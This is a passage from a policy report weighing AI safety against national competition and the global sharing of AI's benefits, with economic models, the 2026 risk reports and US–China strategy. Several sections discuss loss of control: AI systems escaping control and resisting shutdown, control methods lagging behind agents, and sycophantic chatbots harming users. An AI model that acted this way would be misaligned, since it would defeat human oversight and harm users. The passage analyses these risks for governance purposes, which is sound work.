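Even a government that accepts this argument may spend too little on safety, because most of the benefit goes to other countries. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something nobody can be kept from using, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A developer pays the full cost of testing a model and delaying its release, while the whole world benefits from the lower chance of disaster. Companies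 and states are therefore tempted to let others pay.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety programme costs $10 billion and prevents $60 billion of expected harm worldwide. A country that would suffer a tenth of the harm gains $6 billion, so it won't pay for the programme alone, but one that would suffer a quarter gains $15 billion and has reason to. Economists call actors in this position a privileged group, and Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might supply some AI safety in this way. Fear of falling behind a rival could still stop them.

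The shortfall is larger when future generations are counted. Bostrom points out that even a world government would receive only a small part of the value of preventing extinction, because most of the people who benefit don't exist yet and can't help pay for it.

The case for public action on safety is strongest for harms that are too large or too permanent for customers and courts to punish. A company whose chatbot gives bad medical advice may lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has its own reasons to fix the problem. But it would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a pandemic that its model helped start.

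Protection against these harms also has an advantage for people who care about distribution, because it is one of the few possible benefits of AI that nobody has to deliver to each person. A farmer in Malawi needs electricity, a device and a connection to benefit from a language model, but she is protected from extinction as soon as anybody prevents it.

### What the 2026 risk reports found

How much weight these arguments deserve depends on how likely the harms are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which independent experts wrote with guidance from more than 100 others, separates the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI systems into those that already cause documented harm and those that are more uncertain but could be severe. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI improves faster than evidence about its risks appears. Governments that act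 too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

The UN's 40-member scientific panel reached a similar view in its preliminary report of July 2026. As Tanner and colleagues summarise it, the panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users or agree with them too readily.

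The two reports aren't fully independent, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chaired the second. Their agreement is still useful, but it counts for less than agreement between unconnected groups would.

The think tank BISI, in its summary of the first report, *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*, says that 23 per cent of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5 per cent of those are fully open-source. This means about one in seven of the best tools is risky and can be copied by anyone. Only 3 per cent of 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. In 2025, major developers added stronger safeguards to some general-purpose models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

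These figures measure opportunity, not how many people would try to make a weapon or succeed. Testing may not resolve that uncertainty either. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, another summary, notes that pre-release tests don't always predict how systems behave in the real world and that developers often keep important information to themselves.

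Reported harm is increasing. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), using a database from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, counts about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Wider use of AI and more reporting probably explain part of this increase. Societies can survive and learn from most incidents of this kind. These incidents justify ordinary regulation, but the case for ranking safety above everything else depends on the much less certain risk of a catastrophe.

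Supporters of early action reply that evidence from an actual human extinction would come too late to use. Bostrom argues that the usual method of seeing what goes wrong and then improving the rules fails when people can't recover from the first mistake. He also warns that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. So neither side can settle the matter by pointing to the lack of evidence.

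### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones presents a simple model of the choice between faster growth and survival. In the model, a society decides only how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). For simplicity, the model assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors keep the higher consumption for good.

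Jones gives death a value of zero and writes u(c) for the well-being of someone who consumes c. Society then chooses T to maximize the chance of survival times well-being, e^(−δT) × u(c). Population size and the rate at which people discount the future multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the choice.

One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

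Here u′(c) is the well-being that an extra dollar adds, and v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra growth. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to further growth, so the two sides eventually become equal. Society should stop at that point, when v(c) = g/δ.

For the United States, Jones starts with the common estimate that a 40-year-old's life is worth about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, this comes to about $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000, so v is about 6 today. He assumes that AI raises annual growth from its historical rate of 2 per cent to 10 per cent, and tries two values for the risk, both of which he admits he made up.

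If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than five times yearly consumption, so society should never start running the AI. If the risk is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which Jones represents by γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone whose consumption has doubled, and well-being has a ceiling that no amount of money can exceed. With today's American consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life is then 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. Jones gets these results for a yearly risk of 1 per cent:

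| γ | Consumption multiplies by | Years of running the AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The same technology with the same yearly danger could therefore justify accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction or only a one-in-fifty chance. No experiment on AI can settle which is right, because the difference comes entirely from how much people value getting richer.

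In a second version, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. If γ is 2 and growth rises to 10 per cent a year, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent. Replacing fast growth with infinite consumption raises this only to 7.1 per cent, because well-being is already close to its ceiling. (If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones himself finds unappealing.)

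Better health raises the acceptable risk much more, from 4.9 to 29 per cent if AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Extra dollars are worth less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in this way, and people can compare them directly with the years they might lose. So the model supports great caution about AI that would mainly make people richer, but much less about AI that would also help them live longer.

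Jones points out two important omissions in the model. It leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer, which would favour delay. It also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that extinction is much worse will accept less risk than Jones's figures suggest.

### When the gains reach poor people

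Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them. He doesn't calculate what this means for sharing AI's gains. The following example is this report's extension of his model and uses invented incomes and a γ of 2.

In a hypothetical world of two people, one consumes $40,000 a year and the other $20,000. AI would produce an extra $1,000 every year from then on, but launching it carries a one-off risk of killing them both. In Jones's formula, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a share of $40,000. The richer person starts with 6 units and the poorer person with 5, making 11 in total.

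Total well-being rises by 0.024 if the richer person gets the $1,000 and by 0.095, about four times as much, if the poorer person does. The highest acceptable risk is the gain divided by the new total, which is about 0.2 per cent if the money goes to the richer person and about 0.9 per cent if it goes to the poorer one.

Suppose the real risk is 0.5 per cent. Launching the AI is worthwhile if the poorer person gets the money, but not if the richer person does. If its developers promise the money to the poorer person but might give it to the richer one, launching is worthwhile only if the chance that they keep their promise is at least 44 per cent. A government can't fairly use the needs of the poor to justify a risk unless it has a credible plan for getting the gains to them.

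Adding up well-being also hides who bears the risk. If the richer person gets everything, the poorer person faces the same chance of death and gains nothing, so from her point of view no risk is acceptable. And with these numbers, the formula rates the life of anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year as worse than death, which is absurd. Setting γ to 1 avoids this at almost any real income. The extra $1,000 is then worth about twice as much to the poorer person as to the richer one, instead of four times as much, so the argument supports the same conclusion less strongly.

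### The cost of waiting

Jones's result about health leads to a strong objection to putting safety first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. An AI far more capable than humans might prevent most of these deaths. He therefore compares launching such an AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

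The simplest version of his argument compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

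This doesn't contradict *Astronomical Waste*, though the two papers reach very different conclusions. In 2003 Bostrom already thought that people who care only about those who are alive or will exist anyway must balance speed against safety. The 2026 paper adopts a person-affecting view of this kind and leaves the value of possible future generations for later work. Someone who gives those generations much weight will reject the 97 per cent figure.

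Governments could also launch later, after researchers have made AI safer. Bostrom gives a formula for how long to wait. If the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, the formula implies launching once the risk drops below about 19 per cent. At that point, waiting another year would cut the risk by roughly two percentage points, but about 2 per cent of people would die that year from other causes that launching would have saved them from.

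A risk of 19 per cent is enormous, and it comes partly from an assumption that overstates the harm from delay. The formula uses a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, but the world's current rate is only about 0.8 per cent, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people now alive have decades left to live. Using 0.8 per cent lowers the launch point for the next few years to about 6 per cent, which is still far more risk than most people would accept from a new technology.

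The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. If only a quarter of the world's people did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 380 years, so launching would raise the average at any risk of extinction below 89 per cent. But the other three-quarters would face that risk without living any longer.

Bostrom argues that prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, should favour an earlier launch than other people would, because poor, old and sick people have less to lose and many can't wait. That seems right if these people can expect to receive the treatments the AI makes possible. If they can't, the same concern for the worst-off is a reason to delay the launch, or to decide beforehand who will get the treatments.

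In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the accelerationist position he finds in Bostrom's paper as abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom's practical advice is less extreme than the 97 per cent figure suggests. Bostrom thinks safety research will progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours moving quickly towards very capable AI and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He also says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

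His warnings about badly designed pauses are more useful to a government. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or push development into military projects and less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that launching sooner would be safer, except in the case of a pause that never ends.

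### Latecomers and resilience

Safety rules can also make it harder for poorer countries to catch up. Blomquist and colleagues warn that such rules might hold back the use of AI against poverty and prolong old inequities between countries. A $5 million safety audit would be a minor expense for a large American company but could close a start-up in Lagos. Leading companies might even welcome the cost if it kept competitors out.

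Governments could spare most latecomers the cost of the strictest rules by applying them only to developers of frontier models, since few companies in poor countries build such models. This would work well for now. But if the rules apply above a fixed amount of computing power, they will cover more developers as chips get cheaper, unless somebody keeps raising the threshold. At present, a country that already leads in AI would probably make that decision. Limits on who may use the models raise separate problems, because they affect hospitals and schools as well as developers.

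Treating latecomers fairly may also make the rules work better. The World Internet Conference report finds that differences in countries' development and priorities already obstruct cooperation on safety. A country that sees safety rules as a way of keeping it poor has little reason to enforce them, and developers who want to avoid the rules could move there.

Other critics would put less effort into restricting AI and more into preparing for harm. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving fast. But they think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They say the most neglected defence against AI risks is societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

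This is attractive for biological tools because no government can recall a tool once thousands of people have downloaded it. Disease surveillance and fast vaccine production would still help, whether a dangerous virus came from an AI-assisted attacker, a laboratory accident or a bat. If people and organisations do adopt AI slowly, governments will also have more time to build these defences than the speed of technical progress suggests.

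Resilience helps much less against a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover, which is the kind that worries Bostrom most. If an AI system escaped human control and could resist every attempt to stop it, hospitals and backup systems would not be enough. Kapoor and his co-authors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely will want restrictions as well as resilience. According to CADE, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that societies will need layered safeguards and greater resilience.

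Prevention and resilience distribute protection differently. If the United States stops a company from releasing a dangerous model, people in Malawi are safer without paying anything. But resilience has to be built where people live, and Malawi can't afford the laboratories, hospitals and cybersecurity teams that Germany can. A strategy that relied on resilience without paying for it in poor countries would leave their people the most exposed. If the strategy funded a laboratory in Lilongwe, the laboratory could track malaria every year, and a new virus if one appeared.

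## The case for putting national competition first

The strongest reason for putting competition first is that by giving up the lead in AI, a state loses the means to make it safe or to share it fairly. In the earlier example, only a government that led in AI could have chosen any of the three policies, Guard, Share and Sprint. A government that had fallen behind would have had to live with whatever risk the leader accepted and take whatever access the leader offered.

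The US government openly seeks to lead in AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Donald Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On its *AI Action Plan* website, the government says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits.

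The administration wants to cut regulation and build data centres faster. Under the action plan, American companies would sell packages of chips, models, software and standards to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance", so that these countries don't buy from rivals. The United States would deny adversaries advanced chips. If allies sold adversaries the technology instead, Washington could impose tariffs or extend its export controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

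The plan also calls for safety research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for government tests of whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. Part of the reason is competitive, since American models are the most capable and adversaries will probably soon have models with the same dangerous capabilities.

Supporters of this approach often fail to distinguish three claims: that a lead in AI is valuable in itself, that it allows more time for safety work, and that it lets the winner share the technology on good terms. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

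### What a lead is worth

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI agents turn capital into labour. A country with more chips could run more agents, so its economic strength would depend less on the size of its population. The paper also describes two degrees of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but could not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also prevent that retaliation, for example by locating every missile submarine.

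In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million of them to military strategy and another 10 million to weapons research. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

Amodei had already used this idea to defend limits on chip sales to China in his early 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that if China got millions of advanced chips, both powers would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent to military uses. If it didn't get them, the United States and its allies would lead for a time and might extend that lead by using AI to build better AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei has a commercial interest in these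 controls, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

A lead in AI is worth having only if it lasts long enough to use. Rivals can shorten it by copying published research or stealing a model's parameters. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that Soviet spies got key information even from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. It also notes that if AI improves gradually, other states can keep up by adopting it throughout their economies. A country six months behind in building models but much better at using them in factories could end up stronger.

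To persuade people in other countries, the case must also show that one leading country would use its power better than another. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) separates the claim that racing serves a country's interests from the claim that it is morally right. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) Amodei's moral argument is that powerful AI could make repression permanent, so the strongest countries should be democracies. This is a good argument for stopping a dictatorship from dominating the world, but a lasting balance of power would do that too, without American dominance. Amodei doubts that a balance would last, and much of the disagreement depends on whether he is right.

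Democracies could also lose their freedom as a result of winning the AI race. Katzke and Futerman argue that if an AI system could defeat foreign armies, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. Amodei shares this concern and wants a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, with courts and legislatures as well as commanders overseeing such weapons. Legislators would need time and information to put these safeguards in place, and they would have little of either if the project were secret and hurried.

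### Whether a decisive lead would provoke a war

Katzke and Futerman's main objection is that the military argument for racing, if correct, is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work, would let its owner defeat any rival, China would have to treat an American project to build it as a threat to its survival, just as the United States would treat a Chinese one. China might attack the data centres with cyberweapons or conventional missiles before the project was finished.

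Secrecy would probably not prevent this, because a project of that size would be visible in its electricity use, its supply chains and its researchers' movements. If Chinese spies could get inside the project, China could copy the work and shrink the American lead, but keeping them out would give China more reason to attack.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to compete, but they reject an all-out bid for superintelligence. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rivals to sabotage any such bid for a monopoly, first by spying and corrupting the training of models, and in the worst case by striking data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it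 stable, they suggest building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

They recommend more modest ways to compete, such as making advanced chips at home instead of depending on Taiwan, attracting foreign AI scientists and using AI in the armed forces.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but see reasons to doubt that it would lead to a preventive attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. They don't find this fully reassuring, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. This defence is also awkward for supporters of racing, because if China's leaders don't take superintelligence seriously enough to attack an American project, they are probably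 not racing to build it either.

A better answer for supporters of competition is to seek an ordinary advantage instead of a decisive one. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. Better chips and wider use of AI would make the United States richer and harder to coerce, and wouldn't threaten China's survival. But a country that is only somewhat ahead can't dictate safety rules to everyone else, so it would still have to negotiate with its rival.

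### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could use part of its lead for safety work while AI was rapidly improving itself, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei made a related point in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, saying that if the two countries were level, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead.

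A large enough lead in AI lets a country delay a model for safety work without falling behind. If its developers need an extra six months to make their next model safe, a country that leads by 12 months can wait and still be six months ahead. The same wait would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind.

However, a lead leaves time for safety work only if the government chooses to use it that way. A government that gave its lead strict priority over every other goal would never wait, because each month of safety work would shorten its lead by a month. The argument therefore works only for a government that cares more about safety than about keeping its entire lead. It supports competition as a means to safety, but not as the first priority.

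How the country gets its lead matters too. If it gains six months by skipping six months of safety work, it will need all six months to do that work later. Limiting a rival's supply of chips avoids this problem, so export controls fit the argument better than deregulation. But the controls could prompt the rival to invest more in AI, which might shrink the lead.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use its lead to work on safety, since it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the goals people intend. This is a little too harsh, because the action plan includes research and testing and the June 2026 order deals with early government access to frontier models, though neither the plan nor the order requires a company to delay a release.

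Companies don't have an encouraging record either. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, broke the promise. Governments might do better, but a promise to slow down later is hard to keep when a rival is close behind.

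Supporters of racing can also cite Bostrom's point that safety research goes fastest once there are very capable systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who set out the case for racing before criticising it, add that those systems could help with the research. These points are a much stronger reason to give safety researchers good access to frontier models than to release the models quickly or build them in a race.

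Fear of a rival can make even a large risk look acceptable. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally terrible. A government that cares only about its own survival will then go ahead. But if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, the same government would be safer holding back.

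If both countries went ahead and each ran an independent 10 per cent risk of losing control, the total risk would be 19 per cent. Hendrycks and his co-authors contrast such double-digit risks with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, which was a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

### Whether the leader would share on good terms

Amodei offers the most detailed plan for keeping a lead in AI while sharing its benefits. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would supply one another with chips and chipmaking equipment, deny both to adversaries, coordinate safety rules and defend each other. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Countries that weren't natural allies could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually belong. He also wants the coalition to help bring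 AI's benefits to developing countries. If members aligned their rules for approving medicines, for instance, drugs designed with the help of AI might reach patients sooner.

The United States has made no comparable commitment. Under the action plan, it would sell AI to its partners with help from American export and development finance agencies, so some buyers could get loans. But being allowed to buy the technology doesn't help a hospital in Malawi that can't afford it, and a loan helps only if the hospital can repay it.

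Amodei's conditions raise a different problem, because Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim covers everyone, including people under repressive governments. In his essay on export controls, Amodei agrees that everyone should be able to benefit, and says the aim of the controls is to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them better science and medicine. But chips, like AI models, have both civilian and military uses, so withholding them from a country's military can also hold back its research. The coalition could sell finished medicines to countries it denied chips, though this would leave their scientists dependent on foreign companies.

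A national lead in AI doesn't guarantee that the gains will be shared fairly at home either. Amodei warns that powerful AI could bring both extremely fast growth and extreme inequality, and he suggests income support for people who permanently lose work. An American clerk who lost her job to AI might see no benefit from her country's lead unless Congress passed such support.

Poor countries may get better terms while several countries compete to supply advanced AI, because a sole supplier can charge more and attach more conditions. Dhanani (2026) reports in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that countries in the Global South are gaining new choices as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. Competition may therefore help buyers more than any one supplier's generosity. But this is an argument for keeping several suppliers, and a decisive American victory could end that competition.

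### China's case

President Xi Jinping said at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI development should be a symphony of international cooperation instead of one country's solo performance. Mbachu reported in *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (2026) that Xi urged countries to take an inclusive approach and collaborate without rivalry. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and is building AI cooperation centres for members of groups such as the African Union. It also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries.

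*Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese state news portal, interprets the speech favourably. It describes AI as a global public good and compares Western chip controls to early nuclear policy, in which it says powerful states used safety as a pretext for keeping technology from everyone else. It credits China's open-source models with making AI much cheaper for developing countries.

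Part of this argument deserves serious attention, even from readers who distrust its source. A country that depends on American AI could lose access when American policy changes, but nobody can withdraw a model it has already downloaded. China also has reasons to fear American dominance. Katzke and Futerman cite an earlier essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies could turn their military superiority into an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. An official in Beijing could read this and conclude, as American officials do, that a state without the lead must accept its rival's terms.

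Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, is more sceptical of China's AI diplomacy, though he wrote two months before the speech. He thinks China uses training and technology to win support for state control of AI. A Chinese language model might censor material on the right to protest wherever people used it, and China gains leverage over countries that build their systems on equipment from companies such as Huawei. Basu accepts that the training offers real opportunities and that Chinese products are often cheaper.

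Basu also wrote that developing countries had not backed the new organisation China was proposing. The founding members have since signed up, so this is out of date. But a government can join for the training without adopting Chinese views on censorship, and he expected developing countries to keep working with several powers.

The favourable and sceptical readings are compatible, because a country can gain influence by giving others something they want. China offers only 1,000 training places a year, which would be fewer than ten per country if more than 100 developing countries shared them equally. Open-weight models reach many more people and better fit the description of a public good, though only people with chips and electricity can run them.

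The United States also combines help with influence. Mbachu describes young people in Burkina Faso learning about AI in an American-sponsored programme built around American technology, while trainees from Indonesia and Laos learn industrial automation in China along with the Chinese perspective on AI. It would be inconsistent to call one programme generosity and the other manipulation. It would be fairer to judge both by whether the trainees' countries can later change suppliers and adapt the technology for themselves.

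### Whether talk of a race creates one

In 2018 the researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could itself be dangerous. If American officials loosen safety rules because they believe China is racing, Chinese officials may conclude that they need to hurry too, which could make a mistaken belief come true. Rendall and his co-authors quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's more recent judgment that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

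Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that neither the United States nor China has shown the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed the American company Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if the government thinks it is in a race for survival. Some companies benefit from talk of a race. OpenAI, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China.

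Supporters of competition can reply that a government might hide a race to superintelligence, and Rendall and his co-authors limit their claim to how China behaves in public. Rivalry also has causes besides rhetoric. As Hendrycks and his co-authors argue, states look after their own strength because no higher authority protects them. That explains why China and the United States both want advanced chips, but it doesn't show that either is willing to risk losing control of AI to reach superintelligence first.

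Beliefs about the other side matter because they can decide whether holding back makes sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think that the dangers of a race make it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will. The two papers illustrate these situations with the following scores, where higher is better:

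| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

With the trust dilemma's scores, a government does better on average by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than one in two. Talk of a race makes a rival's restraint look less likely, while inspections can make it look more likely. The scores are only illustrations, but they show why the two sides disagree. Those who think the winner would be secure see a prisoner's dilemma, while those who think the winner would probably face war or lose control of its AI see a trust dilemma.

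Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race. This holds in the trust dilemma, where racing against such a rival scores 1 and holding back scores 0. But they argue that nobody can be certain a rival will race, and that each country's choices affect what its rival does.

### Countries outside the race

In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. People in Indonesia would share the danger if an American or Chinese developer lost control of an AI system, and a war over Taiwan could cut off their supply of chips. If Indonesian companies sold controlled technology to China, they could face American tariffs under rules Indonesia had no part in making.

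Someone who puts competition first could answer that Indonesians would have no more say if China led, and that the rivalry at least lets their government bargain with two powers. Indonesia can bargain over prices, training and access, but changing suppliers wouldn't reduce its exposure to the risks that both powers take when they build their next models. Amodei's coalition might give its members some influence over those risks, since they would coordinate their safety rules, but he doesn't explain how much weight a smaller member's objections would carry.

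## Whether AI's gains spread without deliberate sharing

If selling AI were enough to spread its gains to poor countries, governments could concentrate on safety or competition and give distribution no special priority. Mobile phones reached most of the world largely because companies made money from selling them. AI might spread in the same way, but the income from it could still stay in a few countries. A student in Kenya benefits from using a chatbot, for example, while most of the money it brings in may go to a company in California.

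### Cheaper models and free access

Falling prices are the best evidence that markets can spread AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a broad test of knowledge. Processing a million tokens (short pieces of text, each about three-quarters of a word) at that level cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents by October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop. The research group Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

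These prices are for a fixed level of ability. A company in Accra can now buy for pennies what an American competitor used in 2022, but the competitor has moved on to better models. That gap matters a great deal if the two companies are bidding for the same contract, though it makes no difference to a nurse who needs a drug leaflet translated.

Many people pay nothing to use AI. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its paid plans. Around the same time, Google offered many customers of Jio, India's largest mobile network, a free 18-month Gemini subscription. Companies make such offers to win customers, as a believer in markets would expect, and can end them once they have those customers.

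Open-weight models limit what companies can charge, because anyone with suitable chips can run them, including people who want to misuse them. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing about $2,500 could run open models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. A university in Nairobi could probably afford one, but the card costs more than three years' average income in Malawi.

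Use is also growing quickly in some middle-income countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product grew by 36 per cent in Thailand, 31 per cent in Laos and about 25 per cent in Vietnam and Cambodia between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. South Africa's share reached 23.1 per cent, according to IT-Online, compared with 17.8 per cent worldwide. Thailand's growth started from a low level, and its share was still only 13.4 per cent after a further rise in the second quarter, as the Thai news site RYT9 reported in *Microsoft: global generative AI use keeps rising* (2026).

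Better language support seems to be one cause of wider AI use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, used AI less than their incomes and internet access would predict. In South Korea, use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. Nobody had to plan this as aid, but companies have more reason to improve their models' Korean than their Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi.

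### Who is still left out

People without an internet connection can't use even a free chatbot. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated in November 2025 that 2.2 billion people were offline, 96 per cent of them in low- and middle-income countries. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, a higher figure because it covers electricity and computing as well as connectivity.

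People in developing countries are still underrepresented among new AI users. According to *The Next Great Divergence*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70 per cent of them live in developing countries. Those countries have more than 80 per cent of the world's people. In some rich countries two in three people use AI tools, while in many low-income countries the figure is close to 5 per cent.

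Microsoft's estimates show how the gap in AI use between the Global North (broadly, the rich countries) and the Global South has changed. The latest figures come from its second-quarter report, as covered in Al Bayan's *UAE leads the world in generative AI use at 73.3%* (2026). The last column divides the northern share by the southern one.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
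|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the gap has widened in percentage points. But use has grown by about a quarter in both groups, so the ratio between them has barely changed. A gap in percentage points nearly always widens in the early years of a technology, even if poorer countries later catch up because the leaders can't go beyond 100 per cent. These early figures are therefore what one would expect whether AI is going to spread as mobile phones did or the South is going to stay behind for good.

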